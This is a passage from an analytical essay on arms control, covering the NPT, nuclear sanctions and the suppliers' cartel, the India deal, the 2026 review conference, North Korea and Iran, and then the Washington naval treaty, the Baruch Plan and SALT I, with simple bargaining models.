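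Selection could bias these results in either direction. A simple comparison understates the guarantee's effect if the leader protects exposed allies that would otherwise want a bomb, and overstates it if the leader protects states that are content with their position. Hal Brands, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald, also asks how much the promise itself mattered in West Germany and South Korea, and how much the US troops stationed there did. South Korea's weapons programme followed a US announcement in 1970 that a division would leave, which suggests that the troops mattered a good deal.

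A promise not to attack is weaker than a promise to defend. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, partly in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. None of the three had promised to fight for Ukraine, so the invasions are little evidence about the alliances that Bleek and Lorber studied, but they give the next state much less reason to accept a written assurance.

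Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions work mostly by deterring states before any are imposed, so counting only imposed sanctions misses most of their effect. Suppose that ten states consider a weapons programme and eight of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions deters those eight, while the other two go ahead and continue even after sanctions are imposed. A count of imposed sanctions would show two failures and no successes, because it would omit the eight states that the threat deterred.

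Miller tests this using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a separate dataset of US sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws cutting off aid to states that traded in enrichment or plutonium technology without adequate safeguards. After that, states that depended on the United States were less likely to start weapons programmes, and those that did were mostly isolated regimes. The main weakness of this evidence is that treaty membership was growing and exporters were tightening their rules in the same years. The states most exposed to US sanctions also often had US protection.

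The threat was also less credible when it conflicted with Washington's other priorities. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan. In an explanation that Maddux and Macdonald reproduce, Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for now. According to research by Rabinowitz and Miller, reviewed in the same forum, US officials then tried to limit the damage by persuading Israel, South Africa and Pakistan to keep their weapons hidden and untested.

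### Membership itself

States that never wanted nuclear weapons give up little by joining the treaty, so they are more likely to join. A simple comparison of members with non-members would therefore overstate the treaty's effect. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu 2016) tries to correct for this by using states' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each state is to bind itself. Even after this correction, members were less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

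This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself restrains states, but the correction is imperfect because a state that readily joins treaties may still want nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya both ratified the NPT and then ran secret weapons programmes. Sweden would have looked likely to join on almost any measure, yet its restraint depended on what West Germany did.

Membership can restrain a state like Sweden because it reassures governments about each other. In Kaplow's model in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, each state complies only if it expects a certain share of the others to comply, and it revises that expectation as violations come to light. A state with a 90% threshold keeps to the treaty while it expects 95% compliance and cheats once it expects 85%. In data on violations of nonproliferation rules, Kaplow finds strong support for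 the idea that a bad record makes further violations more likely. So near-universal membership has some value of its own, and a well-publicised defection can do harm far beyond the state that defects.

### The suppliers' cartel

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree common conditions of sale. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and decides by consensus. In 1992 the group began requiring non-nuclear states to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities before they could buy reactors or fuel. For most countries this made civilian nuclear trade depend on joining the treaty, a condition the 1968 text did not contain.

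A cartel of this kind is hard to keep together. Suppose five suppliers have one customer each. A sale earns the seller 5 units but creates a danger that does 2 units of harm to every supplier, including the seller. Each supplier is therefore 3 units better off if it sells, whatever the others do. If all five sell, each earns 5 and loses 10, so they would all prefer a ban, even though each has a reason to break it. A seller outside the ban makes it harder to maintain, because a supplier that refuses a customer then loses the sale to the outsider and still faces the danger.

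*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) argues that competition among great powers helps explain how fast and how far nuclear weapons spread. When suppliers act as a cartel, fewer countries can get what a weapons programme needs. Great powers find it harder to cooperate as suppliers when they compete more intensely, and Gheorghe warns that proliferation could speed up in a world with several rival powers. Rivalry makes a sale more valuable, because the seller gains an ally as well as money, and it makes other members less willing to punish a partner they need.

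Kroenig's list of sensitive transfers, grouped here by the year in which help began, is broadly consistent with this.

| Help began | Recipients | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1959 | China, Israel | Soviet Union, France |
| 1971–1980 | Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt | France, Italy, West Germany, and later China (to Pakistan) |
| 1984–1997 | Iran, Algeria, Libya, North Korea | China, Pakistan |

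Every recipient in the last row got its help from China or Pakistan, neither of which belonged to the suppliers' group at the time. Two founding members also provided help in the group's early years. Kroenig dates West Germany's help to Brazil from 1979 and France's help to Egypt from 1980. Twelve recipients are too few to separate the group's effect from a general decline in demand, but the pattern suggests that once the established exporters were following the group's rules, control over the market depended on the states that had not joined.

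### The exception for India

Between 2005 and 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its main rule. India had refused to join the NPT since 1968 and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. By 2005 its power reactors were short of uranium, and the United States wanted India as a counterweight to China.

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civilian nuclear cooperation with India. Under its plan of March 2006, India would classify 14 of its 22 power reactors, running or under construction, as civilian and open them to inspection by 2014, while keeping the other eight closed to inspectors. It also promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and tighten its export controls. In December 2006 Congress created an exception to US law. The IAEA's board approved an inspection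 agreement on 1 August 2008, and the suppliers' group granted its waiver on 6 September, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for conditions. The bilateral agreement followed in October.

The deal did not limit the number of India's weapons or its production of material for them. Supporters argued that inspectors would see more Indian reactors, and that three decades of nuclear isolation after the 1974 test had not brought India into the treaty and more isolation was unlikely to. Critics replied that imported uranium for civilian reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs. The deal also went against a principle NPT members had adopted in 1995, that new supply arrangements should require safeguards on all of the buyer's nuclear material.

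In Verdier's model, leaders must offer a state at least *z* − *c* − *d* to join, where *d* is the sanction for staying out. With the earlier values of *z* = 6, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, the minimum offer was 3. If the deal leads a state to expect that it could stay out and eventually escape the sanction, *d* falls to 0 and the minimum offer rises to 4.

In practice the deal did limited damage to the treaty's membership, because hardly any states were left outside to exploit it. No member left the treaty to seek India's terms, and Pakistan asked for a similar exemption but did not get one. The deal did more damage to the suppliers' group. China agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, saying an older contract covered them, and other suppliers objected but did not stop it. Since 2016 China has also blocked India's application to join the group, citing India's absence from the NPT.

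The deal set an awkward precedent for any nonproliferation bargain. A capable state stayed out of the treaty for 40 years, became useful to the leading power in the meantime, and then received the trade promised to members while keeping its weapons. Brazil and Argentina, which gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in the 1990s, got the same trade.

### Disarmament and the 2026 review conference

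When the treaty's 25-year term ended in 1995, its members extended it indefinitely. In return, the non-nuclear states obtained a set of principles on disarmament, a promise to conclude a nuclear test ban and a stronger system of reviews. The extension decision was their best chance to reopen the bargain, and afterwards the nuclear states no longer needed their consent to keep the treaty in force.

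The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Most of that reduction came from US–Soviet and US–Russian decisions, and the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, New START, has expired. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The frustrated governments that voted for it did not leave the NPT. They seem to resent the nuclear-armed states' failure to disarm and to treat it as a reason to resist new obligations, without making disarmament a condition of staying in the treaty.

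Diplomats from 130 states met in New York in April and May 2026 to review the treaty. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft outcome from 13 pages to eight over five versions and then did not put it forward, because there was no consensus. A major obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The US delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

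The five recognised nuclear powers quarrelled throughout the meeting. The United States accused China of a secret nuclear test, and China accused the United States of trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. But the five cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, as Flatoff and Kimball describe, leaving only a call for "constructive dialogue" that might help future talks. The collusion of the 1960s survives in this narrow form, though the powers now agree on little else. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) likewise blames the five powers' resistance to talking seriously about disarmament, along with the Iran war.

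The conferences of 2015 and 2022 also failed, in 2015 because the United States objected to talks on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 because Russia objected to references to an occupied Ukrainian nuclear plant. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy 2026) notes that three reviews in a row had never failed before. Viet called the third failure disastrous for the regime, which may be too strong. The treaty needs no renewal, so a failed conference changes nobody's legal duties, and earlier reviews failed in 1980, 1990 and 2005. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026) is more measured, concluding that rhetorical support remains strong but follow-through is weak. The next review is due in 2031.

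### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and accepted inspections in 1992. Inspectors soon found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium. In March 1993 it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. In effect, its threat to leave brought an offer that few compliant members ever received.

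That arrangement collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The promised reactors were years behind schedule and were never finished. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served most of the required notice in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested a bomb in October.

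This kind of defection is dangerous under Kaplow's threshold model, but Japan and South Korea, the obvious states to follow, have not done so. Both have US security guarantees, which probably did more to contain the damage than any rule in the treaty, although polls in South Korea regularly find a majority in favour of the country having its own nuclear weapons.

### Iran

Iran is still a party to the NPT, but the inspections on which its membership depends have largely stopped. In 2015 it had accepted tight limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and Iran then enriched well beyond the limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, as the Arms Control Association recounts in *Is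 There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Strikes also hit nuclear facilities in the war that began on 28 February 2026, as Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

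Before the first attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. It has not said what happened to that stock. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, and that in the most recent quarter they inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

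Iran and the IAEA disagree about who broke the bargain. The IAEA (2025) holds that nothing can suspend the safeguards agreement. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that threats and aggression had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Iran's ambassador argued in November that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

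The agency is probably right on the narrow legal point, since the board's finding came before the bombing and the treaty does not excuse a member that has been attacked. But other governments will take Iran's complaint seriously. The treaty never promised members that nobody would bomb their declared sites, and one of the attackers was a nuclear-weapon state within the treaty while the other had never joined. A government weighing full inspection must now consider that its declarations could help an enemy choose targets. It can also observe that North Korea, which left the treaty and built a bomb, has not been attacked in this way, though its artillery within range of Seoul deterred an attack long before it had a warhead.

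Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reports that Azizi, a senior member of parliament, said on 23 November that several drafts were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities. Tehran has reasons to delay. As a member, it can claim a right to civilian enrichment and use the possibility of withdrawal as leverage, as North Korea did in 1993. Formal notice would start a three-month period in which Iran's enemies would have their strongest argument for attacking again.

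## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: shared limits at unequal levels

The NPT gives two classes of members different duties, whereas the treaty that five naval powers signed in Washington on 6 February 1922 put them all under the same kind of limit, set at different levels. It capped each power's total tonnage of capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that were then the strongest warships afloat. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, reprints the treaty text, and the tonnages it lists work out to a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

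| Power | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Ratio | Capital ships kept at first | Aircraft-carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 18 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 22 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10 | 60,000 |

No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building new ones for ten years. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government only had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement and how big the ship would be. That was enough for battleships because they took years to build and were hard to hide.

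### What the strongest builder gave up

In 1921 Britain had the largest fleet afloat, but the United States had more money and a huge building programme, authorised by Congress in 1916. John Maurer judges, in an essay in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, that this programme would have made the US battle fleet superior to Britain's by the mid-1920s. Britain was planning at least eight and perhaps 12 new capital ships in reply.

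When US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference on 12 November 1921, he proposed that the United States scrap 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25, counting ships still under construction (Markle, 1985, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*). The final terms were slightly looser. The United States finished two more battleships and scrapped two older ones, Britain could build two new battleships, and Japan kept the *Mutsu*, which it had hurried to complete. Japan abandoned 14 unfinished or planned capital ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

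It is less clear how much the United States would have built without a treaty. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah was leading opposition in Congress to the naval build-up. Two senators in the US delegation said Congress would never pay for the Navy's plans in the Pacific. President Harding hoped that a generous offer would win over these critics if other countries turned it down. Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the two senators, wrote in his diary a month before the conference that he didn't believe for a moment that Japan or Britain would accept.

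Bruce Berkowitz, as cited by Maurer, concludes that the treaty may have been irrelevant because domestic politics would have stopped the race anyway. Maurer replies that all three governments had expected any agreement to let them build more ships. The US Navy wanted to finish its 1916 programme, and Japanese planners had drawn up options that included a scaled-down programme of new ships. After another year's delay, several more US ships would have been over half built and harder to scrap. Maurer is more convincing because these plans were made before anyone knew how the talks would end. But Berkowitz's point helps to explain why the leading power agreed to a limit despite its advantage.

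An expensive race can make restraint attractive even to a leader with a safe lead. Suppose that the cost of building warships and the fight with Congress over paying for them reduce the leader's value of winning in the earlier payoff model from 9 to 6. The leader then prefers an unequal limit worth 7, however unlikely the laggard is to catch up.

### Why Japan accepted 60%

Japan's navy had wanted 70% of US strength since 1907. Sadao Asada, also writing in Goldstein and Maurer, traces this figure to a calculation about distance. Japanese planners expected a US fleet to cross the Pacific and fight near Japan, and their intelligence suggested that the US Navy thought it needed at least a three-to-two advantage to do so. The US advantage would be 1.43 to 1 if Japan had 70%, just short of that threshold, and 1.67 to 1 if Japan had 60%. The disputed ten points came to 52,500 tons, or one and a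 half ships of the largest permitted size, but both navies thought this difference could decide whether an attack was feasible.

The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, led Japan's delegation and accepted 60%, although the navy wanted more. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States. By Markle's account, naval construction was taking as much as a third of the national budget during a recession. On 1 December Kato warned Tokyo that if the talks failed, the resulting naval race would leave Japan with less than 60%.

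His chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was not related to him, drew the opposite conclusion from the same gap in wealth. He argued that the United States could keep a small peacetime fleet because its industry could build warships once a war began, while Japan lacked that capacity and needed its ships in advance. This was a serious objection to limiting only finished ships, because such a limit does not reduce the stronger side's ability to build more. Kato Kanji also held that a sovereign state had a right to equality, so he considered 70% already a concession.

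The minister thought US bases in the Philippines and Guam mattered more than a few points in the tonnage ratio. In Article XIX of the treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, to add nothing to their repair facilities there and to leave coastal defences as they were. The restriction applied to the US territories of Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not to Hawaii. Britain accepted it for Hong Kong but not for Singapore, which lay just outside the restricted area. Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several smaller island groups.

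Without a well-defended dockyard in the region, a US fleet could do little near Japan in the opening months of a war. Maurer concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The United States gave up little, since Congress was unlikely to pay for the bases. A leader can therefore offer security as an inducement without sharing any technology or promising to defend anyone. But in the wider settlement, Japan also lost its alliance with Britain, which had served it well for 20 years and was replaced by a looser four-power agreement.

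### Reading Tokyo's instructions

Hughes knew a good deal about how far Japan would retreat. A US codebreaking unit under Herbert Yardley, informally called the Black Chamber, was reading Japan's diplomatic cables. Markle sets out Tokyo's instructions of 28 November, which told the delegation to avoid a clash and listed four positions in order of preference:

- a ratio of 10:7 with the United States;
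- a ratio of 10:6.5;
- a ratio of 10:6, with Japan keeping the *Mutsu* and the powers reducing or freezing Pacific defences;
- a ratio of 10:6 on Hughes's original terms, which the delegation should avoid if possible.

The codebreakers probably deserve only part of the credit for the result. Hughes had announced his ratio before Tokyo sent this list, and five days before the list was sent, the US ambassador in Tokyo had reported that there was no need for large concessions. Markle argues that the cables mostly confirmed a course Hughes had chosen. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history by the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, calls the decoded messages "of mixed importance" but credits them with helping to move Japan to its minimum position.

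The cables probably helped most by removing the temptation to settle at 10:6.5. That ratio would have allowed Japan just 26,250 more tons, less than one battleship, and a negotiator worried about failure might well have offered it. Still, the final deal was close to the third position on Japan's list rather than its worst option, so Japan received something for accepting 60% even though its rival could read its instructions.

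The US government closed the unit in 1929, and Yardley, out of work, published its story in 1931. The book sold well in the US and abroad, and it probably did not help those in Tokyo who were still defending the naval treaties.

### Cruisers, submarines and the London treaty

France had demanded as much tonnage as Japan and resented being ranked with Italy. It lost that argument because it had no large building programme to trade away, but it refused limits on smaller warships. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches, but did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers or submarines a power could build.

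The powers built the kinds of ships that the Washington ratio did not cover. Japan built up to the size limit for heavy cruisers, which its navy came to regard as almost capital ships, and developed large submarines to wear down a US fleet crossing the Pacific. By 1930, according to figures Kato Kanji used, Japan had 74% of US strength in auxiliary ships (cruisers, destroyers and submarines) and more than 80% in heavy cruisers. Extending the Washington ratio to these ships would have taken away an advantage Japan had already gained.

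A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit smaller warships and failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree about cruisers. Britain had conceded equality in battleships but wanted more cruisers to protect a scattered empire. In private, the US admiral Hilary Jones warned the Japanese that if the United States could not get them to agree to 60% of American strength, it would use its wealth to build enough ships to impose that ratio.

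The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 used a more ingenious arrangement, which gave Japan about 70% of US tonnage in auxiliary ships overall but only 60% in heavy cruisers, as the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* recounts. The United States promised to leave three heavy cruisers unfinished while the treaty lasted, which kept Japan's actual strength in these ships slightly above 70% of the US level until 1936. Japan's formal rank was thus lower than its real strength. The powers also agreed to start no new capital ships until the end of 1936, according to the text reproduced by NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, though France and Italy stayed out of the limits on cruisers.

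The submarine limits showed a weakness in fixed ratios. Japan got equality with the United States, at 52,700 tons each, but its navy had asked for 78,000 tons. The navy wanted submarines to attack battleships, not other submarines, so it cared little how many the United States had. For that purpose, equal limits that cut its planned force by a third were worse than a smaller share of a larger total.

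Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted the treaty over the objections of Kato Kanji, who by then headed the Naval General Staff. Opponents claimed that Hamaguchi had infringed the emperor's command of the armed forces, although the emperor had urged him to conclude a treaty. A gunman shot Hamaguchi that November, and he later died of the wound. Japan's army invaded Manchuria the next year. From 1933 a new navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced out the senior officers who had supported naval limits.

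On 29 December 1934, the date of Hull's *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The deadline was two days later for ending the treaty on 31 December 1936, the earliest date possible. Notice from one power ended the treaty for all five, so Japan's notice also freed the United States and Britain to fortify their Pacific islands.

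### Why the treaty failed

Japan said it was leaving the treaty because of its unequal rank. The accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, called for "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Saito said Japan would discard half its navy if the United States, Britain and Japan adopted a common maximum, according to a press report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Hull answered that the United States stood for equality of security, not of armaments. A common maximum was a much larger demand than it sounded, because the United States had two oceans to guard and equal fleets would have left Japan supreme in its own waters. The superpowers later used equal ceilings of this kind for some of their missiles.

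But Japan had lived with the 60% ratio for more than a decade, and its navy did not always consider it a bad deal. In 1928, a confidential navy committee described by Asada found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" because it limited much richer rivals to a fixed margin over Japan. This is better evidence than the public complaints of 1934, since the committee had no foreign audience to impress. The committee still insisted on a 70% ratio for auxiliary ships.

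Growth outside the limits also weakened the treaty. As cruisers and submarines improved, the battleship ratio became a poorer guide to who would win a war, and governments had to negotiate again. Each conference reopened the argument over rank. Maurer points out that the new competition was still much cheaper than the one the treaty had stopped, so it is a poor reason to call the treaty worthless. But it does make the treaty only a weak counterexample to the claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that major powers have not restricted a powerful military technology without a ready substitute. Several substitutes for battleships were available in 1922, including aircraft carriers, for which the treaty itself set generous limits.

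Political change in Tokyo best explains the timing. The battleship ratio was the same in 1934 as in 1922, but different people were judging it. Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and nobody after him had the authority to overrule the Naval General Staff for long. In February 1923, Japan had already adopted a defence policy that named the United States as the main enemy and called a clash inevitable. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria, then tried from 1933 to regain it.

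The ratio also helped change Japan's politics. Cutting the fleet left fewer careers for officers, and the naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. According to Asada, three of the young officers involved in the assassination of another prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes affected by these cuts. The treaty had reduced Japan's spending and made its home waters safer, but the officers who had to live with Japan's lower rank saw little benefit from the savings and came to doubt that the country was safer.

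## US–Soviet arms limits, and China's refusal to join them

Under the naval treaties, Japan accepted a lower limit than its main rivals for more than a decade. Nuclear powers have been less willing to do that. A common explanation is that mutual restraint needs parity, because a leader sees no reason to stop while it is ahead and a laggard will not agree to stay behind. In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs. In 1972 it was roughly level with the Soviet Union, and since 2019 it has sought limits on a Chinese arsenal far smaller than its own. Only the 1972 talks succeeded, as we would expect if restraint needs parity. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control fails mainly because inspections reveal too much.

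### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority to run the dangerous parts of nuclear energy everywhere. It would control uranium and thorium, manage the plants that made bomb material and do all research on nuclear explosives. States could still operate research reactors and some power stations under licence. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator.

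*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed that the United States stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union would have had to give something up much sooner. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through, losing almost nothing.

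Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, and the commission would work out methods of control separately. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support of the US approach that day, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). In December ten members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

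Each side asked the other to go first. In the earlier payoff model, a laggard with a 90% chance of catching up expects 2.7 from a race and 5 from an equal limit. Baruch offered an equal limit only at the end of the process. If the United States had stopped partway, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb and no secret programme, an outcome worth 0. Joining was therefore better than racing only if Stalin thought the United States had more than a 54% chance of finishing.

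Stalin almost certainly put it much lower. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up his. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes this recollection alongside Stalin's cables from late 1946. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the US administration had stopped expecting agreement by mid-1946, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda purposes.

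US officials also disagreed about how long their lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime science, estimated three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought 20 years more likely, but the lead lasted about four. A government that accepted Groves's estimate had little reason to hurry or to make the offer more generous.

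The other major dispute was over inspection. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), the US envoy in Moscow called it the basic issue that Gromyko's proposal obscured. In October, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned that the Soviet position seemed to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This was a small concession, since the veto still applied there. Soviet delegates later accepted only periodic visits to declared sites and said almost nothing about hidden ones.

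### Why inspections can block a deal

Coe and Vaynman start from the premise that arms races waste money on both sides, so some agreement should nearly always leave both better off, whatever the balance of power. Even a government that values military superiority should prefer to have it at a lower cost. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why states fail to reach such agreements, because enough inspectors with enough access would catch any cheat.

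But inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of an army. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better by attacking or outbuilding it.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. Opening that office to inspectors would have helped prove that Iraq had disarmed, but would also have shown Saddam's enemies how to reach him.

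In the model, state B may arm in secret while state A watches. In each period, arming costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Both sides multiply payoffs in the next period by δ, which is less than 1. Let *S* be what the two together save by avoiding conflict or a race, *N* what B can expect once armed, and *V* what B can expect if the deal collapses. B keeps to the deal if

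δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*N* − *V*) − *k*.

The left side is the reward B risks losing, and the right side is what it expects to gain by cheating. The other requirement concerns *W*, the value to A of turning on B while B is open to inspection. The two sides have 1/(1 − δ) to divide in total, and the deal survives only if

1 + δ*W* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Suppose δ = 0.9, so the total is 10, and conflict without inspections leaves A with 6 and B with 3. Arming costs 0.1 per period and succeeds one time in five.

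| B's value once armed (*N*) | Chance of detection needed to deter B | Highest *W* the deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36% | 6.5 |
| 7 | 61% | 6.3 |
| 8 | 86% | 6.1 |

As the gain from cheating grows, inspections must detect more attempts while revealing less useful information. In the bottom row, they must detect nearly nine attempts in ten while adding no more than about 0.1 to the 6 that A could already get from a conflict. These detection rates assume that inspections leak nothing useful, and leaks would raise the required rates.

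This helps explain why agreement was so difficult in 1946. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less when each side already has a hundred. Baruch proposed a complete ban, which would have required inspections in the Soviet Union, where secrecy also concealed how weak the war had left the country. A map of Soviet factories would have been especially dangerous in the hands of the only government with atomic bombs, so the power gap added to the risk of inspection.

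Even so, the gap between the two powers explains the failure of the 1946 talks better than the dispute over inspections does. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and nothing in his cables suggests that less intrusive inspections would have changed his mind.

### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

In 1964 the United States, which had about four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, proposed a freeze on both sides' long-range bombers and missiles. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences indefinitely.

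| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed, if older launchers were scrapped | 710 | 950 |
| Missile-defence sites allowed | 2 (1 from 1974) | 2 (1 from 1974) |
| Interceptors allowed per site | 100 | 100 |

The Soviet Union thus had 38% more launchers. Nixon could accept this because the United States led in what the agreement left out. The United States had about three times as many heavy bombers and twice as many warheads, and it could station aircraft at European bases within range of Soviet territory. The agreement also did not count British and French nuclear forces.

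The agreement's largest omission was the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun to deploy missiles whose warheads could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union had not. The US Navy was refitting 31 submarines, with 16 launch tubes each, to carry missiles with about ten warheads apiece. Those 496 launchers would carry nearly 5,000 warheads, but the agreement counted them the same as 496 launchers carrying one warhead each.

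The freeze also stopped the Soviet Union from building launchers that the United States had no plans to match. In return, the Soviet Union got limits on missile defence, where it feared US technology. A working defence might have let one side strike first and then intercept the other's surviving missiles. As in 1922, the United States was partly trading away something its legislature might not have funded. In 1969, the US missile-defence programme had survived in the Senate only by the vice-president's casting vote. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that Nixon's negotiators pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in the ABM Treaty. That is probably why the treaty appealed both to people who wanted fewer weapons and to people who wanted a US lead.

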